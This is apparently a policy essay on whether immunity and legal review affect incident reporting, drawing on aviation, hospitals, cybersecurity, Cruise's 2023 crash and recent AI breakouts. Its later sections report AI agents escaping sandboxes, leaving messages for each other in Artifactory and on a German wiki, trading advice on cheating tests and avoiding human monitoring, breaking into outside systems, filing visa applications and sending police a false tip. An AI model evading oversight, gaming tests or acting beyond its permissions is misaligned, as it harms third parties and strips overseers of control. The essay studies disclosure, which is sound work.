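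On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

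The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting program in spring 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported incidents, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and reckless flying. Linda Connell later ran the program's successor at NASA. She told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the FAA had received no reports after six months.

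Pilots had reasons to doubt the promise. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that they had helped the FAA study near collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s, and believed that it had manipulated their data or left it out. The FAA had also run a scheme for reporting near misses from 1968. An industry representative told Congress that the scheme lost its immunity provision after about a year, and that the FAA then abandoned it because so few reports came in. He was arguing for immunity, so his account is not neutral.

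The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else would have to receive the reports. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Charles Billings, a NASA scientist.

The FAA had also offered immunity in 1975, so the promise alone cannot explain the difference. The change in who received the reports probably mattered more. But pilots' and controllers' organizations also began urging their members to take part, and Connell says a senior FAA official insisted on making the immunity "really strong".

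### How the protection works

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace has 10 days to send NASA a report. An analyst may phone with questions. NASA then deletes everything that could identify the people involved and returns the date-stamped part of the form that has the pilot's name on it. NASA keeps no copy of that part, so the pilot has the only proof of filing.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections. First, the FAA may not ask NASA for the report or use it, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from radar, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license as long as the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report on time, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years.

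Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the board that investigates crashes. Both kinds also go to the FAA, and the names stay attached. The system therefore mostly collects near misses and lesser mistakes. In the invented AI case, a system like this would suit the failed escape attempt in January better than the March break-in, which investigators might treat as a crime.

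In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed NASA's reporting system, thought that a reporting program could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but that "use immunity is essential".

A dispute in 1979 partly tested this view. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, wanted to abolish the waiver and told Congress that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. The president of the pilots' union predicted that nobody would provide detailed information if the FAA could then build a case against them.

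The two sides compromised. From July 1979 the waiver covered only the person who filed the report, instead of everyone involved in the incident, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. The program had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year. In 2023 it received 106,087, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Much of that growth came from more flying, online forms and copies of reports from airlines' own programs, but people were clearly willing to report without complete immunity.

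### What two million reports can and cannot show

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. The yearly count is a poor measure of candor because it follows air traffic. It fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to reduced flying during the pandemic. Also, no one knows how many incidents go unreported.

The count also cannot show whether the reports are accurate. The FAA warns that nobody investigates most of them. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. Some people who have broken a rule may also minimize their blame in their reports, although the FAA thinks this is becoming less common.

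The content of the reports is better evidence. Reynard found that more than 70% of them contained admissions of human error. One early report came from a pilot flying near Las Vegas at night. A controller had told the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second report of its kind, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there. The pilot had broken no rule, so immunity was probably not the only motive for writing.

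Air traffic controllers had a harder choice because the FAA is both their regulator and their employer. Between 2001 and 2011, they sent at most 1,689 reports a year directly to NASA. The FAA set up a separate confidential, non-punitive program under a labor agreement, and controllers filed 8,474 reports through it in 2010 (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations*). NASA officials said these reports were also more candid and detailed, but this was only their impression.

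### Denmark changed three things at once

Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before a new law took effect and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. This increase looks like strong evidence for immunity.

The law dates from 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that people who report an incident within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The public cannot obtain the reports, and an official who reveals one commits an offense. An employer can still retrain a controller or take them off duty, but not as a punishment.

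The same law also made reporting compulsory, with fines for failing to report, and regulators listed the events that people had to report. Many of these were minor deviations and technical faults that controllers had not reported before. Controllers had already been reporting aircraft that got closer together than the rules allow, and those reports rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports of comparable events rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). These increases are large, but much smaller than the 65-fold rise in the headline figures.

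Controllers also got more feedback on their reports. Their employer set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, who told controllers what had come of their reports and replayed radar recordings at twice-yearly briefings. The Danish figures fit all three rival hypotheses about reporting, because the law reduced fear, punished silence and widened the definition of a reportable event.

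An earlier Danish episode gives clearer evidence about fear. In 1997, freedom-of-information rules forced the regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. The following year, the number of reports was half that of 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), which was written for the regulator. No new penalty explains the drop. But two years' figures cannot rule out other causes, and pilots may have worried as much about prosecutors or employers reading the published reports as about journalists doing so.

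The Danish reports were also useful. The regulator learned from them that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout, and ran a safety campaign. Reports of such incidents rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year over roughly the same period, so the fall is not explained by people generally losing interest in reporting.

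### A legal privilege for hospitals

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) drew American hospitals' attention to aviation's methods. It distinguished reporting systems that hold hospitals accountable from those that help them learn. Congress supported the second kind with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets a hospital send error reports to a "patient safety organization", an outside body that analyzes reports from many hospitals.

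The act makes these accounts confidential and privileged against plaintiffs and regulators, with narrow exceptions, such as one for evidence of a crime. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose. The patient's lawyer can still obtain the medical chart, because the privilege does not cover original records. But the hospital can withhold its analysis of why the pharmacy's software did not catch the mistake, if it prepared that analysis for a patient safety organization. The act also bars the hospital from punishing the nurse for reporting the error in good faith.

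State courts have narrowed the privilege where it conflicts with state reporting duties. In 2014 Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use it to withhold the kind of information that state rules required in incident reports. Two years later the court clarified that a hospital that meets its state duties can keep its other safety material privileged. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents", and in 2017 its Supreme Court held that the federal act did not override that right. In 2024 a federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly, holding that a document can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes.

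If California or New York copied the hospital privilege for AI developers, courts could likewise decide that it did not cover the critical safety incidents that developers must already report. Information that developers volunteered would then be better protected than information they had to report.

There is little evidence that the act made hospitals safer. In 2012 the federal health department's inspector general reported that hospitals' internal systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients in October 2008. For 61% of events, hospital staff had not thought the event was reportable. For another 25%, staff usually reported such events but had not done so this time. The first patient safety organizations were only then starting work, so these figures describe reporting before the act could have had much effect. But they suggest that most missing reports had little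 to do with fear of lawsuits.

By 2019, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% told the inspector general that the organization's feedback had helped them prevent further safety events, which is encouraging but is the hospitals' own opinion. The inspector general also found that 25% of Medicare hospital patients suffered some harm in October 2018, compared with 27% ten years earlier. The two studies used somewhat different methods, so this small improvement is uncertain.

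In *Another Look* (The Health Care Blog, 2009), the physician Robert Wachter argued that hospitals had been wrong to embrace incident reporting without question, although he credited reporting with a central role in aviation's safety record. One difference is that harm is more frequent in hospitals. When a quarter of patients suffer some harm, a hospital can find plenty of problems by reading a sample of charts, and more reports may only add to a backlog.

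### Protected companies stopped sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered protection to companies themselves. A company that follows the act's rules cannot be sued for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as an internet address the hackers used. The act also exempts this information from public-records laws and limits regulators' use of it. It required the government to set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a system through which companies and agencies could exchange these signs almost instantly.

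The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, according to a Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit reported by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The number of threat indicators they shared fell by 93%, FedScoop reported.

The legal protection stayed the same, so fear of liability does not explain the fall. An earlier audit found that participation rose in 2019 and 2020 under the same law, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA, which runs the system, partly blamed a federal partner that stopped sharing because of security concerns about transferring its data. The inspector general also faulted CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

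Participants may have had little reason to stay, since the earlier audit found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop an attack. In September 2025, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* concluded that CISA had met the act's requirements but still had not decided the system's future.

The act is a limited guide to AI incident reports, because a threat indicator mostly describes an attacker. In the invented case, the developer could probably have shared the exposed password and the route its agent took without mentioning that it had muted an alert. The act shows that legal protection is not enough to keep companies sharing even fairly unembarrassing facts, but it did not test whether protection would make them admit their own failures.

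The protection is also temporary. The act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the following month. A law approved in September 2026 set its latest expiry date as 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Information that companies share before the act expires stays protected, so the uncertainty affects future sharing. *Donald Trump's AI task force takes on the hacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force met in November to discuss, among other things, how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The act, which is the main law that already offers some of that protection, was due to expire a month later.

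### Protecting an employee and protecting a company

Besides offering immunity, the two aviation systems that worked best kept reports away from the officials who punish people and showed reporters that somebody had used what they wrote. NASA sends each reporter a reply and a safety newsletter within days, and the FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes an advisory committee that keeps aviation groups informed about the program. The cyber-sharing system offered legal protection but little visible benefit, and hospitals could not be sure of the limits of their privilege until a court ruled. No study separates the effects of these conditions, but immunity seems to work much better when the other conditions are present.

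The aviation waivers also protect individuals, who are easier to keep anonymous than companies. Airline and air-taxi pilots alone sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, so if one anonymously reported that its agent had broken into a university cluster, anyone at the university could identify the developer. Removing identifying details also removes useful information. Until 1995, NASA's database omitted the make and model of the aircraft as a concession to aviation groups. An AI incident report that omitted the model's name would be much less useful to the customers running it.

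A company that wants leniency from the FAA for its own violations must use a different program. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), for example, describes one for manufacturers, which disclose violations to the FAA itself, as polluters do to the EPA under its Audit Policy. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns companies using a similar program that the FAA need not grant leniency. The FAA can also shut down a company if it doubts that the company is qualified to do its work. A company that confesses therefore still depends on officials' discretion, which is what a developer worried about state leverage would most want to avoid.

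Protecting employees could still bring out facts that a company would rather omit. An engineer at an AI developer may fear a manager more than a federal agency, and Denmark's law protects against discipline by employers as well as prosecution. Under a similar rule, an engineer might have reported January's escape attempt to an outside body, though even with that rule the company's lawyer would have had just as much reason to leave it out of the official report.

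As the reporting inequality implies, immunity is also less useful to a company that does not expect to be caught. Commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, reader Justin Philip Flores pointed out that controllers and radar operators can see what happens in the air without a report, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what developers volunteered. Filing a NASA form is an easy way for a pilot who has just crossed a line on a controller's screen to get protection, but a developer whose agent has escaped unnoticed has much less need of it.

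## What happens when lawyers control an incident report?

In the invented case, the engineer wrote a full account and the lawyer edited it. In practice, a lawyer often gets involved earlier and can decide whether anyone writes a full account. The best evidence comes from data breaches, where lawyers now run many of the investigations, and from a 2023 robotaxi crash, after which the company published many of its employees' internal messages.

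### Why companies call a lawyer first

American law gives lawyers two ways to keep an investigation out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with an outside expert who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their experts prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Like the hospital privilege, these protections do not hide the underlying facts. If the university in the invented case sued, it could still demand the surviving logs, but it might not get an expert's report on how the muted alert let the agent run for nine hours.

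Legal privilege gives a company a reason to let its law firm hire the technical investigators. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, note that outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that the security firm CrowdStrike carried out in 2020. But a company can lose the privilege by showing the report to an insurer or, in some courts, to a regulator.

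A court can also order a company to hand over a lawyer-controlled report because the investigation served business purposes as well as legal ones. In 2019 a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which reported to the lawyers on how the bank's defenses had failed. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give that report to the customers suing it. The bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had circulated the report to dozens of technical employees, and the court concluded that Mandiant would have written much the same report without any lawsuit. A court ruled similarly against the convenience-store chain Rutter's in 2021.

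### Investigations without a report

Schwarcz and his co-authors held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because a report would have to "document all the screw ups".

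When lawyers did allow a report, they controlled its wording. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a server was vulnerable. Several lawyers also kept recommendations out. If investigators list nine improvements and the client makes only three of them, a plaintiff can use the other six against the client after the next breach.

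These habits distort the record. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented in one. Investigators said that spoken advice was hard to follow when it involved thousands of network addresses, and was lost when the employee who had heard it left. One complained that evidence could be lost while investigators waited for a lawyer to relay a question.

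The lawyers mainly feared plaintiffs, but regulators also lost information because they could not obtain reports that were never written. One regulator had almost stopped asking for reports for that reason. Lawyers also cooperated more with some agencies than with others. One always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission because his client dealt with it regularly and needed to protect the relationship. Many saw little point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which they thought would either lack the staff to pursue a case or punish the company regardless. A state insurance regulator said it could usually get what it wanted from insurers because it could threaten their licenses. In these accounts, agencies with power over a company got more information when cooperation seemed to earn the company better treatment.

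Interviews cannot establish how common a practice is, and Schwarcz and colleagues do not claim that theirs do. But the lawyers' accounts are more believable because they describe conduct that many readers would criticize. The lawyers may also be more cautious than the risk of a lawsuit warrants, since most breaches never lead to one. The researchers suspect that some law firms stress secrecy partly because it keeps them in charge of the work.

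Existing laws that protect companies when they share information about cyberattacks do not solve this problem, because they only help if somebody has written the information down. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for everything a company produces in responding to a breach, whether or not a lawyer takes part. The company would keep the privilege even after showing the material to regulators or insurers. They also suggest a rule of evidence like the one that generally stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove earlier negligence. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specified forensic facts and analysis.

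They would not extend the privilege to security work done before a breach. Plaintiffs can usually obtain documents from that work already, and most interviewees thought this did little to discourage it, although some lawyers toned down alarming assessments. The proposal's weakness is that its value to outsiders depends on which facts companies must disclose. Lawyers would still write the disclosure, and plaintiffs could not check it against the full analysis, which would be privileged.

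### What Cruise knew, and what it reported

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) published the resulting report, which was headed "Privileged and Confidential". Smith (2024) writes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

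At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had apparently driven on with the woman under it. Managers discussed this at two meetings before 8 a.m. By the time Cruise briefed its regulators, more than 100 employees had received the information.

Cruise planned to play regulators a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions, expecting the video to make the events clear without explanation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had already asked by email how the car behaved after the impact. As staff prepared for the call, notes recorded the deputy general counsel's view that the car's dragging of the pedestrian was the "biggest issue candidly". During the call the video kept freezing. The engineering director paused it after the impact to answer questions and never restarted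 it. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Staff later marked the question about the car's movement as "not discussed" in their notes.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had its briefing an hour later. Its officials said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full version, but that a poor connection might have hidden the end. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials. They soon asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said it had.

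Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written report within a day. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the draft, and company policy required the deputy general counsel and the communications director to approve it. During the review, staff changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and deleted a statement that the car was undamaged. Nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report. Some employees later said they had thought the form covered only the collision itself.

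The ten-day update also left out the dragging. The paralegal asked colleagues for news of the incident and of the woman's condition. One replied that there was no news, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA there were no updates. No lawyer checked the text. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in a written crash report on 3 November, after GM pressed for it and Cruise's chief legal officer insisted on being "complete and accurate".

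A third regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), oversees paid rides. In a written answer on 19 October, Cruise told the CPUC that the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition" by pulling out of its lane. Cruise used accurate engineering language but did not mention that the car had dragged a person. The full video, which Cruise attached, showed the dragging.

The authorities responded as follows:

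| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | October 2023 | Immediate suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 settlement |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million fine and additional reporting duties |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise had first offered the CPUC $75,000 when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). The suspension did far more damage than the fines. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere and cut its workforce by 24%. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition. But the DMV based the suspension on both the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it, so the loss was only partly a penalty for poor reporting.

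### Fear, bad judgment or the press?

Cruise's wish to manage the press best explains what it told the public. Early news stories blamed its car and left out the driver who had hit the woman first. Executives wrote that they were "under siege" and focused on correcting those stories. Even after learning that the car had dragged her, they kept their original public statement. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, which they knew by then was false. One employee wrote that leadership was inclined not to share more "unless we're backed into a corner".

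The same preoccupation shaped the regulators' briefings, but it does not fully explain the omission from the federal report. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing the report. Under the reporting inequality, a company gains almost nothing by leaving a fact out of the text if the regulator is about to watch it on video. Carelessness better explains that first report, since Cruise had assigned it to someone who did not know the central fact and had given the reviewers no checklist.

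Fear of regulators may help explain why nobody corrected the record. The DMV's director was visiting Cruise that day for a meeting originally meant to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet, so the company had that expansion at stake. One interviewee recalled hearing that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet" when the DMV did not notice the dragging. That account is secondhand, and Quinn Emanuel did not conclude that the planned expansion influenced the briefing.

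Quinn Emanuel found no evidence establishing that employees intended to mislead regulators. The Justice Department later charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, and Cruise admitted to submitting a false report. A company may agree to make such an admission to avoid a trial, but Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies it investigated. Bad judgment probably caused the first omission, but it is a weaker excuse for the month that followed, because Cruise's lawyers knew about the dragging and NHTSA had asked what happened after the impact.

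### Redaction leaves the regulator informed

Other companies have given NHTSA crash details but kept them from the public. Since 2021, a standing order from the agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some entries from the public version of their reports as confidential business information, including the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the written description of the crash. Tesla routinely withheld all three. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, made its descriptions public.

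NHTSA could still read everything Tesla submitted and question the company about it, so redaction protects a company from reporters, rivals and some plaintiffs but not from the regulator. Other engineers lose the most, because they cannot learn what went wrong from a table recording a crash at 20 miles per hour. The public also cannot judge whether the regulator responded sensibly.

In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer had to report some driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. The longer deadline might have helped Cruise's paralegal find out about the dragging. But companies could still claim confidentiality for their descriptions, and Tesla kept doing so that year for crashes involving its new robotaxis in Austin.

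### What legal review gets right

Lawyers also corrected some of Cruise's mistakes. On 13 October, when a communications employee was about to tell another reporter that the car had stopped immediately, a company lawyer objected: "I don't think we can say this." The chief legal officer later prevailed over a colleague who thought the 30-day report did not need to mention the dragging. A reviewer who asks whether each sentence is true can make a report more candid.

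Early theories about an incident are often wrong. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who learned that hackers had compromised the IT director's computer and immediately concluded that this was how they got in. Timestamps later showed that the attack had begun earlier. The same lawyer described a preliminary report that accused a company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", which went well beyond the technical facts. Lawyers also complained that some investigators' recommendations were stock advertisements for their own services.

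Legal review can also protect employees. An engineer who writes "I should have caught this" at three in the morning may be wrong about the cause and will not want to defend the sentence in court years later. Quinn Emanuel concluded that responsibility for disclosure should rest mainly with Cruise's senior lawyers and government affairs staff, not with an engineer who had no training in regulatory compliance. But a company's lawyer represents the company, so an engineer needs a separate lawyer if the company would benefit from blaming them.

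These arguments justify checking facts and marking guesses as guesses, but not deleting an established fact because it is embarrassing. A lawyer who doubts an engineer's explanation can write that the cause is still unknown and leave the account of events unchanged.

### A form that keeps the facts

Cruise's omission shows the limits of a general question. The federal form requested post-crash details in a free-text box, which a writer could fill without including them. A direct question, such as whether the car moved after the first impact, would have forced somebody to find out or give a false answer. For AI agents, the equivalent question would be what the agent did after it first left its permitted environment, and when it stopped.

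The incident report form should separate observations from explanations. One part would list events with times and the evidence for each, and another would give possible causes and say how confident the investigators were. Lawyers could then edit the explanations heavily without changing the timeline. The form should also allow "unknown" and "not checked" as answers to every question, because a blank could mean either of these or that the writer preferred not to say.

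In the invented case, such a form would ask for:

- the route by which the agent reached the internet
- every alert that fired, whether anyone had muted it, and who responded
- earlier attempts by the same system or a previous version
- the dates on which the incident began, the developer discovered it and staff first told a manager
- any logs that the developer had lost, with the hours they covered

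The lawyer's version doesn't fully answer any of these questions. A company could still lie, but it would have to lie in answer to a specific question, which is riskier than leaving a sentence out of a summary.

Companies should submit original evidence with their answers. Cruise's written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and the agency learned of it from the video Cruise uploaded. An AI developer could attach the relevant logs, removing passwords and personal data and marking each removal. The regulator should receive the file itself, since something as ordinary as a bad internet connection can disrupt a presentation.

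An engineer who investigated the incident should sign the factual part of the report and be able to attach a disagreement that the lawyers cannot remove. Cruise's paralegal could not have known that the draft omitted the most important fact, but the engineering director would have noticed at once. The engineer who signs should also approve any later statement that there is nothing new to report.

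A form cannot recover information that nobody recorded. If a lawyer tells investigators not to write a report, the company can truthfully say that none exists. It would still have to answer questions about what happened, and an agency could require it to keep the logs and the names of the people who examined them until the agency had finished its questioning.

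## Do AI developers' own reports show a chill?

Outsiders know how Cruise wrote its crash reports because the company published its law firm's findings. For AI incidents, they mostly have to rely on public statements, a few dates and what employees have told reporters.

If AI developers fear governments, the clearest sign would be a long gap between noticing an incident and reporting it to officials. The gap should be longest for incidents that only insiders know about. Developers should also report later or more vaguely after a government punishes one of them over a report. Delays in noticing incidents are harder to interpret, although a frightened company may also choose not to look.

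Few of the filings that could show a chill are public. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the European Commission has confirmed receiving one from OpenAI without saying when it arrived. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary of critical safety incidents reviewed by the Office of Emergency Services as due on 1 January 2027. No breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition of such an incident, so the summary may contain very little. A sparse summary could mean that companies were afraid to report incidents, or that the law required them to report few. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents broke into and government evaluators.

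### Five incidents and their dates

The best documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The dates below draw on OpenAI's August technical report, Hoefer's account of the Anthropic incidents, press coverage of the Australian breach, and Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Whom it told, and when | Detail |
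|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connection found on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July, the EU on an unclear date | A blog post, then a technical report of more than 30 pages |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May, for about two months | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | The public on 5 September, the EU on a date the Commission won't give | A short public statement |
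| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health portal | June | About a month before telling the government | The Australian government in September | An email to a general inbox |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | By early October | The US government, then the public in October | What the model did and why |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Philadelphia police in early October, then the public | What the model did and when |

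Both long delays after discovery were OpenAI's, and in both cases the company could reasonably have hoped that nobody else would trace the incident to it. It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in within two days of the alert, but the victim had already announced it. The reporting inequality predicts this pattern, though five incidents are far too few to confirm it.

### Hugging Face: missed warnings and a fast disclosure

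OpenAI had warnings long before 19 July. On 8 May an agent in training tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the software that supplied agents with approved packages, and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using messages they left for one another there. Around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked Artifactory out of service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

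OpenAI therefore disclosed the break-in two days after discovering the problem if the count starts with the July alert, or eight weeks after if it starts with the internal team's observation in May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize in early July how significant the agents' messages were. In this they resemble the doctors who did not report a drug reaction because they did not recognize it as one. Nothing in the timeline suggests that staff kept the earlier escapes quiet because of a government.

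Fear doesn't explain the speed of the July disclosure either. According to The National (2026), Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in their own records. OpenAI could not have kept its role secret for long, so it had almost nothing to gain by staying silent.

The technical report is still more candid than the law required. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the break-in did not meet California's reporting threshold. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed what the public still did not know, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that took and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered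 all three questions in August. The equivalent in the invented case would be telling readers about the proxy, the disregarded alert and the failed attempt in January.

OpenAI's account of a breakout is more guarded in its wording than in the facts it discloses. One heading reads "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". It had also hired outside experts "to assist counsel", the arrangement that breach lawyers use to keep findings out of court, but the timeline still became public.

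However, the full account took five weeks to come out. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies' incidents went further than the companies first disclosed. An honest investigation would produce such corrections, but so would a policy of saying as little as possible at first.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behavior, but limited them to roughly one week of activity and a few days in its offices. Their review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own report of it. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups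 depend on the developer for access and want to stay on good terms with it. If he is right, reviewers too may hold back, out of fear of the company rather than the state.

It is also unclear what US officials learned from OpenAI, and when. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The FBI declined to comment when The National asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities.

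### The German wiki: known for weeks, then exposed

The DseWiki case is a better test of candor because OpenAI apparently knew about it and did not tell the public. The company's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, where they exchanged advice on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitoring. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August.

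Seetharaman and Satter report that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people told them that some OpenAI investigators wanted to investigate such activity more widely, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. The sources did not say whether the advisers were worried about regulators, plaintiffs or the press.

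OpenAI gave two reasons for not disclosing the incident. It called the wiki a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had not followed human intentions, and considered it "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in that report. The second reason is not very persuasive, because the August report covers other activity that OpenAI considered separate from the breach, including the attack on its own systems, partly to give "a more complete account".

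OpenAI confirmed the incident within a day of Reuters publishing the story but did not say when it had learned of it. This is close to what Dye's model predicts, because outsiders could check whether the incident had happened but not when OpenAI learned of it.

The date of OpenAI's report to the EU would help show whom the company feared. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the report but would not say when it had arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI filed it before the Reuters story, the company told a regulator that could fine it about an incident it had not disclosed to the public. Reputation would then explain the public silence better than fear of the state. The drug maker Questcor similarly told the FDA about patients' deaths that it did not mention to its investors. If OpenAI filed after the story,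 the exposure may have prompted the report. Narrow definitions may also matter, since TNW notes that an incident with no demonstrated harm has no obvious reporting deadline under EU rules.

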